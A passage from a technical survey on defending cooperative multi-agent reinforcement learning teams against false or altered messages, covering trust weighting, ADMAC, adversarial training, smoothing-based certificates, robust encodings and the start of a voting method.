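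4. The receiver combines these explanations into hypotheses $h$ about the whole group. With six agents and at most one liar, there are 13 hypotheses: everyone is truthful, or one of the six is telling one of two kinds of lie. With eight agents and up to three liars, there are 577.
5. It scores each hypothesis and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$S(h) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(Z)\,\Vert\,P(Z\mid X,h)\big)+\log P(h), \qquad P(h\mid \text{messages}) = \frac{e^{S(h)}}{\sum_{h'}e^{S(h')}}.$$

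Here $Q(Z)$ is the distribution described by the messages, $P(Z\mid X,h)$ is the distribution expected from the positions $X$ if hypothesis $h$ is correct, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. $P(h)$ is the probability of $h$ before any messages arrive.

6. The confidence weight $c_i(j)$, receiver $i$'s estimate of the probability that sender $j$ is truthful, is the total probability of all the hypotheses in which $j$ tells the truth.
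7. The graph network draws a sample $z_j$ from each message and multiplies its contribution by the weight:

$$f_i = \sigma\Big(W_0 z_i + \sum_{j} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|\mathcal N_i||\mathcal N_j|}}\, W_1 z_j\Big).$$

$W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $|\mathcal N_i|$ is the number of agents within range of agent $i$, including itself. If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary graph network layer. A sender with a weight of 0 has no influence.

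The autoencoder and the kernel learn only from honest observations, so the designer does not have to anticipate particular attacks. In the picture task, Mitchell and colleagues set the filter's sensitivity so that honest senders had an average weight of 0.9.

### Why position matters

As a simplified example of the effect of distance, suppose each encoding is a single exact number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The receiver believes that any sender has a 5% chance of telling a plausible lie and that at most one is lying. Agents A and B are close together, with a correlation of 0.9, and both send 1. Agent C sends −1.

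If C is next to the other two, with the same correlation, its weight falls below 0.001 and theirs stay at almost 1. If C is so far away that its encoding should be unrelated to theirs, its weight is about 0.95. A median would treat both cases alike, even though the same message is strong evidence of a lie in the first case and almost no evidence in the second.

In the picture task, a version of the filter that judged each message separately left accuracy at 54.0% against an attacker optimized for it, compared with 63.5% for the full method.

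The positions must therefore come from a source that the attacker cannot alter. If C could make itself appear distant, it would keep its high weight. This requirement is a serious one for connected vehicles, whose false messages are often about their position.

### What an omniscient attacker can exploit

An attacker that knows the filter can look for the most harmful message that still gets a high weight. If C is next to A and B in the example, an honest encoding would probably be close to 0.95. Sending −1 would achieve nothing, but sending 0 would still get a weight of about 0.71.

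Mitchell and colleagues trained such an attacker in two stages. They first penalized it for moving far from the honest message, because the filter would give a distant message almost no weight and the attacker would learn little from sending it. They then removed the penalty so that the attacker could find the most damaging message within the filter's tolerance.

An attacker also has more freedom when it has few close neighbors, because the Gaussian process then predicts its message less precisely. Several corrupted neighbors can make each other's false messages look credible. If A and B were the corrupted agents in the example and C the honest one, the calculation would be the same, and the filter would suppress C's message.

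The filter also judges each time step separately and ignores what the senders do. An attacker can therefore repeat a small error without building up a bad record, or send an observation that doesn't match its own movements. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking for both, which would leave an omniscient attacker with fewer options.

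## Checking messages against the receiver's own observations

Attention does not protect a receiver from corrupted messages. In TarMAC, the method of Das and colleagues, a sender can raise its own weight through the signature it supplies. A softmax function turns the messages' scores into weights, so if a corrupted message scores 10 and seven others each score 0, the corrupted message gets $e^{10}/(e^{10}+7)$, or 99.97%, of the total weight.

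In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) exploited a similar weakness in image-recognition networks that use attention. They altered a patch covering 0.5% of the image, which drew the network's attention to the patch and reduced accuracy to as low as 0%. They also found that standard gradient attacks, which adjust an input step by step in the most harmful direction, tend to miss this weakness because they barely change the attention weights. A team that relies on attention could therefore appear safer in a standard test than it is.

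To protect the receiver, the weight has to depend on evidence that the sender does not control, such as the receiver's own observations.

### How ADMAC weights messages

Yu and colleagues call their defense ADMAC, short for Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication. At each time step, the receiver chooses an action as follows:

1. It updates its memory with its latest observation. Messages do not enter this memory, so a false one cannot distort it directly.
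2. From the memory, a network computes a base preference vector $b$, which has one number for each possible action.
3. For each message $j$, another network computes a preference vector $u_j$ from the message and the current observation.
4. The reliability estimator takes the memory, the observation and the message, and outputs a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1.
5. The receiver adds up the weighted preferences and applies softmax to get the probability $p[k]$ of each action $k$:

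$$v = b + \sum_j w_j u_j, \qquad p[k] = \frac{e^{v[k]}}{\sum_l e^{v[l]}}.$$

Suppose there are three actions and the base vector is zero. Two honest messages each give the preferences (2, 0, 0), and a corrupted one gives (0, 6, 0). If all three messages have weight 1, the total is (4, 6, 0), and the receiver takes the bad second action with probability of about 0.88. If the estimator lowers the corrupted message's weight to 0.1, the total is (4, 0.6, 0) and that probability falls to about 0.03.

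Unlike attention weights, these weights do not have to add up to 1, so a corrupted message cannot gain weight at the expense of honest ones. Keeping the preference vectors separate also makes the effect of each weight predictable. Yu and colleagues prove that adding a message always raises the probability of the action it favors most, and that a higher weight raises it further. If $a$ is the total without the message, $u$ the message's preferences and $k^*$ its favorite action, then

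$$p[k^*] = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{w(u[k]-u[k^*])}\,e^{a[k]-a[k^*]}}.$$

No entry of $u$ is larger than $u[k^*]$, so the denominator shrinks as $w$ grows. There would be no such guarantee in a network that mixed all the messages together in its hidden layers, where lowering one message's weight could have unexpected effects.

### Training the reliability estimator

Training has three stages. Yu and colleagues first train the policy and the message encoders without any attacks. They then run the trained team to collect about 300,000 examples for the estimator. Some of these examples contain honest messages, some contain random numbers, and the rest contain honest messages that a gradient attack has altered to make the best action less likely. The agents do not act on the altered messages, so the attacks do not change the course of the episode. In the last stage, the estimator learns to predict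 each example's label from the receiver's memory, its observation and the message.

A message is labeled reliable if it favors the best action, the one the receiver would most likely have taken without any attack. A message favors an action if its preference for that action is above its average preference across all actions. For example, if the first action is best, (2, 0, 0) is reliable because 2 is above the average of 0.67, while (0, 6, 0) is unreliable because 0 is below the average of 2.

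This rule doesn't account for the harm a message does when it favors a worse action even more strongly than the right one. For example, (10, 19, 0) counts as reliable because its value for the first action, 10, is just above the average of 9.67. If the receiver adds it at full weight to the two honest messages above, the total is (14, 19, 0), and the second action has a probability of more than 99%. Even an estimator that predicted every label correctly would accept this message. The labels also depend on the policy already being good. If the honest team would have chosen a poor action, the estimator learns to reject messages that point to a better one.

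### Comparison with other defenses

Yu and colleagues compared ADMAC with TarMAC, which has no defense, with adversarial training, in which the team meets attacks while it learns, and with Sun and colleagues' voting method. They used three tasks with five agents each:

- a version of FoodCollector;
- a version of Predator Prey in which all the agents must reach a stationary prey on a 10 × 10 grid, using learned messages;
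- Treasure Hunt, in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, and has to guide the others to it with learned messages.

The attacker changed each message with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. It added random noise, picked the most harmful of ten random messages, or altered the message with one large gradient step or five smaller ones. The score was the average number of time steps the team needed to finish, so lower is better. Yu and colleagues trained each system five times and ran 500 test episodes for each setting.

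They report the results as curves. The vertical scales of the plots give a rough idea of how much the completion times varied across the four systems and the attack probabilities:

| Task | Noise | Best of ten random messages | One gradient step | Five gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoodCollector | 16–24 steps | 16–28 | 15–35 | 16–28 |
| Predator Prey | 12–20 steps | 12–26 | 12.5–30 | 12–22 |
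| Treasure Hunt | 16–24 steps | 15–45 | 15–55 | 15–45 |

ADMAC performed best overall. Adversarial training did better than TarMAC under strong attacks but slightly worse without attacks. The voting method was slow even when nobody attacked because it relies on consensus. The test also put this method at a disadvantage because, at an attack probability of 0.3, an agent with four teammates often gets more corrupted messages than it can outvote.

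The attack with one gradient step has the widest scale in all three tasks. The five-step attack could change each entry of a message by up to 1.5 instead of 1, so a well-tuned version should have done at least as much damage. This suggests that the tests did not come close to the worst case.

To find out which parts of ADMAC matter, Yu and colleagues tested it with all the weights fixed at 1 and with an ideal estimator that always knew the correct label. With fixed weights, the separate preference vectors did not slow the team down and sometimes made it slightly more robust. The learned estimator added considerable protection, especially against deliberate attacks, and the ideal estimator did best. Yu and colleagues take this last result as support for their labels, but the support is weak because knowing which messages favor the best action gives the ideal estimator information about that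 action that no real receiver would have.

The learned estimator's accuracy varied by task, as Yu and colleagues report next to their plots:

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FoodCollector | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator Prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Treasure Hunt | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The estimator was least accurate in Treasure Hunt, where each agent has exclusive information about its own treasure. The researchers also rank Treasure Hunt as the task in which communication matters most, so the team needed an accurate estimator there more than in the other tasks.

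### Ways around the estimator

A small weight limits a message's influence only if the preferences are also limited. If the corrupted message in the first example gave (0, 60, 0) instead of (0, 6, 0), a weight of 0.1 would still leave a contribution of 6, and the bad action would again have a probability of 0.88. A designer could restrict every preference to between $-B$ and $B$. A message with weight $w$ could then multiply the odds of one action over another by at most $e^{2wB}$. With $B=3$ and $w=0.1$, that is a factor of about 1.8. But if the attacker can raise the weight to 1, the factor is about 403, so a useful certificate would also need a limit on the estimator's errors. ADMAC limits neither the preferences nor the estimator's errors.

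The attacks in the experiments were designed to make the best action less likely, but their stated objective did not include making messages look reliable. The gradient attack used in training had the same aim as three of the four test attacks, although it produced different messages. An adaptive attacker would look for a message that expresses a harmful preference and still receives a high weight. In the example, (0, 6, 0) with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.6 to the bad action. A milder message, (0, 3, 0), with a weight of 0.9 from the estimator adds 2.7 and raises the bad action's probability from 0.03 to about 0.21.

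The attacker can also time its false messages. ADMAC's tests altered messages at random, whereas Standen and colleagues use knowledge of the target system to select which messages to alter, which agent to mislead and when. In the earlier example, Blue had never been to the upper left, so it had no memory that contradicted Red's false report. An attacker that knows where Blue has been can send false reports only about places Blue hasn't seen.

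### Comparing a sender's messages with its actions

The receiver may be able to observe the sender even if it can't see what the sender describes. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023), each agent sends its observation in a form that others can understand. The receiver works out what it would have done in the sender's place and compares this with what the sender did. If Red reports that its own food is just to the east and then moves west, its action doesn't match its message.

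A different action is not always suspicious, since two actions may be equally good. The receiver therefore uses a value function $\hat V$, which estimates the return from taking an action in a given situation. If $s_j$ is the situation that sender $j$ reported, $\pi_i$ the receiver's policy and $a_j$ the sender's actual action, the receiver calls the action inconsistent when

$$\hat V(s_j, \pi_i(s_j)) - \hat V(s_j, a_j) > \rho,$$

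where $\rho$ is a threshold. Trust starts at 1 and determines the probability that the receiver uses the sender's messages. After each step it rises or falls, and the change is larger when the sender has a longer record of that kind of behavior. With a step size of 0.5, for example, a sender with four inconsistent actions in ten steps would lose 0.2 after the latest one.

Piazza and Behzadan tested the trust method in a task where agents try to cover as much of a grid map as possible. Three cooperative agents shared the map with a self-interested one that had learned to send misleading messages. At first, the trust method did about as well as a filter that rejected unusual messages. The researchers then retrained the cooperative agents alongside the self-interested one, which changed the honest messages too. The filter became ineffective because it could no longer identify honest messages,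 while the trust method worked as before. However, the trust method distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the self-interested one.

The method requires agents that can see each other act and that share a policy, or at least have access to each other's policies. It can expose some lying senders that Kazari and colleagues' detector would miss, but only if the lie concerns something that should affect the sender's own actions. The position of the blue food doesn't affect Red's best move, so Red could lie about it and its actions would still appear consistent with its report.

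### Trust that builds up over time

ADMAC evaluates each message without a record of which senders have misled the receiver before. Such a record can expose senders that attack only occasionally. In *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* (2024), each transmission comes with a noisy trust value that is lower on average for malicious senders. The receiver adds up each sender's values, takes the highest total as a reference and eliminates senders whose totals fall too far below it. The expected gap between the totals of honest and malicious senders grows without limit, even if the malicious ones behave honestly most of the time.

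How long it takes to identify a malicious sender depends on how often it attacks. Suppose honest transmissions have an average trust value of 0.7 and malicious ones 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A sender that attacks in 20% of steps averages 0.64, so after 100 steps its expected total is 6 points below an honest sender's. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the gap is only just noticeable. A sender that attacks in 2% of steps takes 10,000 steps to stand out as clearly, far longer than a 200-step episode of FoodCollector. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to attackers that change how often they attack.

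A single trust score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) keeps a probability distribution for the trustworthiness of each agent and each tracked object. A newcomer and a sender with a long but mixed record can then have the same average trust, but the newcomer's distribution will be much wider because there is less evidence about it.

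Agents can also learn whom to trust by trial and error. *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) studies agents on a grid that must agree on the value 1 while unreliable agents always send 0. At each step, an agent adopts a value chosen at random from its own and those of the neighbors it trusts, and may start or stop trusting one neighbor. In an example with nine agents, the wrong value spread to everyone without this mechanism. With it, the unreliable agent's three neighbors stopped trusting it within two steps, and all the honest agents agreed on 1. The learned rule takes only the current trust settings as input, not the messages, so the agents would have to learn again if a different neighbor became unreliable after training.

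*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) describes a filter added to three simulated drones that had already learned to fly in a V formation. The filter learns from 100 normal flights how each drone's reports usually change, and replaces an abnormal report with an average of recent ones. It identified corrupted messages almost perfectly (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999), but reduced the average formation error by only 6.8%. The improvement ranged from 9.5% for random noise to 3.8% for messages that repeated an old position. Detecting a false report evidently helps little if the replacement is poor. The tests did not include attackers that imitate normal patterns.

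An operator with records of whole episodes can look for corrupted agents afterwards. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) studied simulated traffic lights that learn which neighbors to communicate with. Its detector looks for unusual patterns in each agent's actions and choice of communication partners. With 10% of agents corrupted in a grid of 100, the detector achieved an AUC of 0.982 both when the corrupted agents always chose the same action and when they coordinated their attack. In a grid of 25, the AUC was 0.843 when the attack reversed the agents' traffic readings, and a version of the detector that used only the agents' behavior reached 0.917 against coordinated attackers. These last two results are less certain because 10% of 25 is only two or three agents. The system can cut a flagged agent's communication links without retraining the team, but by then the other agents have already acted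 on its messages.

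## Training senders and receivers to tolerate altered messages

The defenses described so far filter, combine or weight the messages a receiver gets. A designer can instead train the agents to choose good actions even when some messages are wrong, or redesign the messages so that errors do less damage. Most of these methods add little computation during execution, but they usually protect only against the kinds of error the designer planned for.

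### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts an attacker into the simulator and trains the team while it is under attack. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and $\mathcal B$ for the set of permitted attacks $\nu$, the designer looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi_\theta,\nu\Big].$$

This minimax problem has the same form as R-MACRL's, but the designer improves the agents' policy instead of a filter. Nobody can solve it exactly for large neural networks, so designers approximate a solution by alternating between the two sides:

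1. Train the team without attacks until it communicates well.
2. Freeze the team and train an attacker whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Freeze the attacker and train the team against it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

When either the attacker or the team is held fixed, training the other is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for attackers that alter observations and actions. A designer can treat a fixed attacker of this kind as part of the environment without changing the value of any policy, so standard algorithms still work.

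However, the alternation may never settle. Suppose an attacker adds 0.3 to the first coordinate of the food's position, and Blue learns to subtract 0.3. If the attacker then switches to subtracting 0.3, Blue's correction doubles the error to 0.6. Blue learns to add 0.3 instead, the attacker switches back, and the final policy works only against the last attacker used in training.

### Small changes and unlimited changes

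In the 2021 paper *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues studied agents that detect objects using learned features they send each other. A barely noticeable change to one agent's features could severely reduce accuracy, although the attack weakened as more honest agents contributed. Adversarial training made the system more robust to such changes.

Sun and colleagues had no such success against an attacker that could completely replace two of an agent's messages. In FoodCollector, they switched between training the victim and the attackers every 200 epochs (800,000 steps), for ten rounds. In InventoryManager, they trained both sides for 10,000 episodes and then alternated five more times, with 1,000 episodes per turn.

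The adversarially trained agents were no more robust than agents without a defense. Against learned attackers, both kinds sometimes earned less than an agent that never communicated. Adversarial training also failed in a third task, in which nine agents each saw a small patch of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages to identify it.

Sun and colleagues suggest three reasons: the large number of agents, the receiver's uncertainty about which messages are corrupted, and the size of the changes. They did not test these hypotheses separately. If two of eight messages are corrupted, there are 28 possible pairs. In FoodCollector, the researchers shuffled the messages before passing them to the policy, which halved the training time. Shuffling may have made the corrupted messages harder to identify, because the receiver could not learn to distrust particular senders.

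Sun and colleagues' own method, which votes over subsets of the messages, did much better than adversarial training with the same information, so a more robust solution to the tasks was possible. Adversarial training can sometimes help against large changes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, which had five agents instead of nine or ten, it gave some protection against strong attacks.

Learning to handle large changes is much harder than learning to ignore small errors. If a reported position can be off by at most 0.1, a policy can respond the same way to every position in that range and still make good use of the report. But if a message could contain anything, the policy has to choose well whatever the message contains, so it can't rely on that message alone. It has to learn to check messages against each other.

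### Training against more kinds of attack

Training against several attackers makes it harder for agents to specialize in beating one of them. *Communication-Robust Multi-Agent Learning by Adaptable Auxiliary Multi-Agent Adversary Generation* describes MA3C, a method by Yuan, Chen and colleagues that takes this approach. It trains the attackers as a team to ruin the agents' coordination, and they can attack each channel differently. An evolutionary procedure produces a population of these attackers, and the agents train against it as it changes, much as R-MACRL's filters do.

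A population is useful only if its members differ. ROMANCE, a related method for attacks on agents' actions, includes this requirement in the attackers' training objective. In Lee and colleagues' summary, the attackers minimize

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p} L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{\text{div}}(\phi),$$

where $n_p$ is the number of attackers and $\phi_j$ the weights of attacker $j$. $L_{\text{opt}}$ falls as an attacker does more damage, $L_{\text{div}}$ rises as the attackers behave more differently, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If $\alpha$ were 0, all the attackers could converge on the same trick.

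DMAC, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, deletes messages during training instead of altering them. They noticed that learned communication is often concentrated on a few channels. In one of their tasks, 30% of the channels between T2MAC agents carried nearly 70% of the communication, so losing a few channels could do great harm. For each pair of agents, DMAC trains a masking agent that decides at every step whether to block the pair's channel. A team of nine needs 36 of these. They share the reward

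$$\hat r = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t\,(w_1 r_t + w_2 n_t) + \xi},$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $n_t$ the number of blocked channels, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If both weights are 1, and ignoring discounting, blocking four channels and cutting the return to 10 earns 1/14. Cutting the return to 10 by blocking 14 channels earns only 1/24. The masking agents therefore learn to find the few channels that matter most, and the team retrains without them.

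Ma and colleagues then tested the retrained teams against attackers that altered messages. With T2MAC, the teams won between 60.4% and 70.4% of games under a learned attack in the four tasks, compared with 27.8% to 45.8% without a defense. Retraining recovered 54 to 61% of the win rate lost to the attack with T2MAC, and 60 to 66% with I2C. Win rates without an attack also rose, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Communication also became more evenly spread across channels. In StarCraft with T2MAC, the standard deviation of channel use fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while the average barely changed.

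These results suggest that a team that depends less on any one channel also suffers less when a message is false. However, they come from DMAC's developers, Ma and colleagues, who write that the retrained team faced "the same attack" as the original one. This leaves open whether the attacker learned again after the team had changed. The filters discussed earlier did much worse once the attacker could learn again.

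Lee and colleagues' IBAL framework also trains agents to cope when coordination breaks down, but it attacks their observations and actions rather than their messages. At the start of each episode, it randomly splits the team into two groups. It then blanks the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group, as measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It also occasionally replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that have little connection to what the larger group is doing. Whenever the team succeeds in at least 80% of episodes, IBAL raises the maximum probability of these replacements by 10%, so the attack gets stronger as the team learns.

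The table shows average win rates in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight marines. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes each entry of one agent's observation by 0.1 in a harmful direction. Wolfpack alters the actions of one agent and then those of the teammates that respond to it.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One marine missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
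| No defense | 92.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| Against FGSM | 98.0% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 10.4% | 21.9% |
| Against Wolfpack | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
| ROMANCE | 98.1% | 90.9% | 33.3% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| IBAL | 99.3% | 95.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% | 87.0% |

The teams trained against FGSM or Wolfpack did well against the attack they had trained on but won less than 14% of battles under the interaction-breaking attack. ROMANCE's varied population of attackers did not solve this problem, since they all alter actions to lower the team's return. IBAL won 87% of battles with a marine missing, which is more impressive than its score against its own attack because it did not train with missing marines.

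The kind of attack used in training matters as well as its target. In a test on the same map, training with the selected entries blanked gave a win rate of 88.4%. Adding random noise to them instead gave 78.1%, with wide variation between runs, and a gradient attack on them gave 38.5%. Like Ma and colleagues' results, these favor training with missing rather than misleading information. But Lee and colleagues did not test IBAL on teams that exchange messages, so its value against false messages is unknown.

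### Penalizing sudden changes of action

A designer can also discourage a policy from reacting strongly to small changes. Smoothness regularization adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau,m)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau,m+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $m$ contains the honest messages, $\tau$ is the receiver's history and $\delta$ is a change to the messages of size at most $\varepsilon$. The penalty $R(\theta)$ is the largest shift in the receiver's action probabilities that any such $\delta$ can cause. Training approximates this maximum, for example with a few gradient steps, and then adjusts the policy to increase the return minus $\lambda R(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

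For example, suppose Blue moves north with probability 0.7, northwest with 0.2 and east with 0.1. If an altered message changes these probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty is about 0.03. If it changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 instead, the penalty is about 0.63.

ERNIE, which Bukharin, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this type of penalty to observations. In Lee and colleagues' tests on six StarCraft maps, it raised the win rate under FGSM by 7 to 16 percentage points, but training directly against FGSM did better on every map. Under the interaction-breaking attack, teams trained with ERNIE won at most 18% of battles on any map, about the same as undefended teams. Blanking an observation changes it too much to stay within the ball where the penalty keeps the policy smooth.

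A smoother policy has a smaller Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which its output can change per unit change in its input. Suppose a policy network has two layers. The first stretches a change in the input by a factor of at most 1.5, the second by a factor of at most 2, and the nonlinear function between them never stretches it. Each action's score then changes by at most $L = 1.5 \times 2 = 3$ per unit. If the best action leads the second best by $g = 0.9$, an attacker can close the gap from both sides at once, so the best action is certain to stay the same only if

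$$2L\varepsilon < g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{0.9}{2\times 3} = 0.15.$$

To withstand the change of 1.2 in Red's coordinate with the same lead, the policy would need a Lipschitz constant below 0.375.

Such a policy would also ignore honest reports. If food at 0.6 and food at −0.6 require different actions, the policy has to switch actions somewhere between them. It therefore cannot always act correctly for both positions if messages can be off by more than 0.6, half the distance between them. Training cannot overcome this limit as long as the receiver has only that message to go by.

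### Guarantees for small changes

The smoothness penalty does not guarantee robustness, because it measures the policy only at messages seen in training, and the search for the worst change may miss the actual worst one. The calculation with $L$ proves a limit on how much the network can react, but multiplying the layers' factors usually sets that limit too high for a large network. Two other methods aim for more useful guarantees, and they differ in what they assume the attacker can change and in what they prove.

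*Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Multi-View Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CroMAC, which treats each message as a separate view of the state of the world and combines the views into one vector, the joint representation. During training, CroMAC computes a lower limit on each action's estimated value under bounded changes to an encoded version of the state. The receiver can then choose the action with the highest lower limit. If two actions have estimated values of 10 and 9 but could fall to 5 and 8 respectively, it would choose the second.

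The guarantee therefore applies to the encoded state, not the messages themselves. A small change to a message might move the joint representation far enough to leave the permitted region, and the certificate does not cover that case. The limit also applies to the network's estimated value, so the team's actual return can still be lower if the network overestimates an action.

CroMAC's method of combining the views, called a product of experts, could be another weakness. In its usual form, each view is a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the combined mean is

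$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

If seven views each have a variance of 1 and a corrupted eighth view has a variance of 0.01, the corrupted view gets 100/107, or about 93%, of the weight. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum variance.

The second method certifies decisions under changed observations. Mu, Ruan and colleagues describe it in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in 2022. It builds on randomized smoothing, in which an agent runs its policy on many noisy copies of its input and takes the most frequent action. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most frequent action has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other action has a probability of at most $p_B$, then no change shorter than

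$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the choice. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.26.

The agent has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If this chance is 1% for each of nine agents and the errors are independent, at least one certificate is wrong about 9% of the time. Mu and colleagues use a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of wrong certificates and accounts for each agent's importance. They certify the agents' actions at each step and use a tree search to find a lower limit on the team's total reward. Their experiments covered teams of two and four agents.

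A designer could apply the same mathematics to messages by treating them as part of the input, but certifying Blue's action against a change of 1.2 with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.94. FoodCollector's coordinates run from −1 to 1, so this much noise would hide most of the information about the food in Red's message.

### Messages that are harder to distort

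The distance between honest messages limits how much change a receiver can tolerate, so a designer can also try to move the messages further apart. Suppose Red reported only which quarter of the map contained the food, by sending one of the four points (±1, ±1). Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a receiver that picks the nearest point would correct any change shorter than 1. But Blue would then have to search the whole quarter.

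Information-bottleneck methods learn what to leave out. Ding, Du and colleagues' *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, from 2024, trains messages to keep what the receiver needs and little else. The objective has the form

$$\max\ I(M;A) - \beta\, I(M;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $M$ the message representation, $A$ the chosen action and $X$ the agent's features. A larger $\beta$ removes more detail. With less irrelevant detail in the message, noise has fewer ways to affect the action. But a bottleneck can also remove the repetition that helps a receiver repair damage, and it doesn't stop a corrupted sender from choosing a different valid message.

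Herm, which Song and colleagues published in October 2026, instead uses the long random vectors described earlier. To encode a number, it takes two of these vectors, one for the lowest possible value and one for the highest, and replaces the first part of the low vector with the matching part of the high one. The higher the number, the longer this part is. With 256 entries and a range from −1 to 1, Herm takes 205 entries from the high vector to encode 0.6, 218 to encode 0.7 and 52 to encode −0.6. The vectors for 0.6 and 0.7 therefore differ in 13 places, while those for 0.6 and −0.6 differ in 153.

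Song and colleagues measured how well the encoding preserves the similarities between observations. They ranked pairs of observations by similarity, did the same for the corresponding pairs of messages after transmission, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a 9 × 9 grid without noise, Herm scored 0.88 and a neural encoding scored 0.86. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation twice the messages' typical largest entry, Herm scored 0.62 and the neural encoding scored 0.44.

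The researchers also attacked the messages with FGSM, changing each entry by a fixed fraction of the typical largest entry. They compared Herm with CroMAC and with MAIC, an existing communication method to which they added Sun and colleagues' voting defense. The table shows success rates on two StarCraft maps and in Hallway, a simple task in which every message matters.

| Task | Size of change | CroMAC | MAIC with voting | Herm |
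|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5m_large | None | 16.3% | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| | 0.1 | 10.7% | 44.1% | 58.3% |
| | 0.5 | 0.5% | 15.1% | 18.6% |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | None | 64.5% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| | 0.1 | 10.5% | 60.8% | 68.5% |
| | 0.5 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 25.1% |
| Hallway 4 | None | 99.3% | 5.3% | 100% |
| | 0.1 | 16.2% | 0% | 99.0% |
| | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 92.7% |

Herm's advantage is clearest in Hallway, where it lost only about 7 percentage points under the strongest of these attacks. On the first StarCraft map, its advantage came mainly from a higher success rate before the attacks. At the largest change, it kept 28% of that rate, while MAIC with voting kept 31% of its own. CroMAC's sharp drops do not show that its certificate failed, because Song and colleagues do not report whether the attacks stayed within the certified region.

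They also tested projected gradient descent, which takes five smaller steps. It did less damage than FGSM at the same nominal size, although taking several steps normally allows a stronger attack. This is probably because its total change to a message was more tightly limited. With FGSM, changing all 256 entries of a message by 0.3 moves it a distance of $0.3\sqrt{256} = 4.8$, in units of the typical largest entry. The five-step attack had to stay within a ball whose radius appears to be 1 in the same units. Even under this weaker attack, MAIC with voting scored slightly higher than Herm in two of the four StarCraft comparisons. Song and colleagues attribute Herm's losses to its simple structure, which gives the attacker's gradients a direct path back to the messages.

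A corrupted sender could also exploit the way Herm combines messages. The receiver gives more weight to observations that differ from its own, because they add more new information. If seven of eight messages have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the receiver's own observation and a false one has a similarity of 0, the false message gets about 24% of the weight, instead of the 12.5% it would get under equal weighting. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so one message can have at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another, whereas unrestricted attention scores have no such limit.

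## Voting over subsets of messages to obtain a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun et al., ICLR 2023) presents a voting method called the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). Its guarantee covers changes of any size to at most $C$ messages per time step, whereas those of CroMAC and policy smoothing cover only small changes. AME works because, when only a few messages are false, most small subsets of the messages contain no false ones.

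### How the ensemble chooses an action

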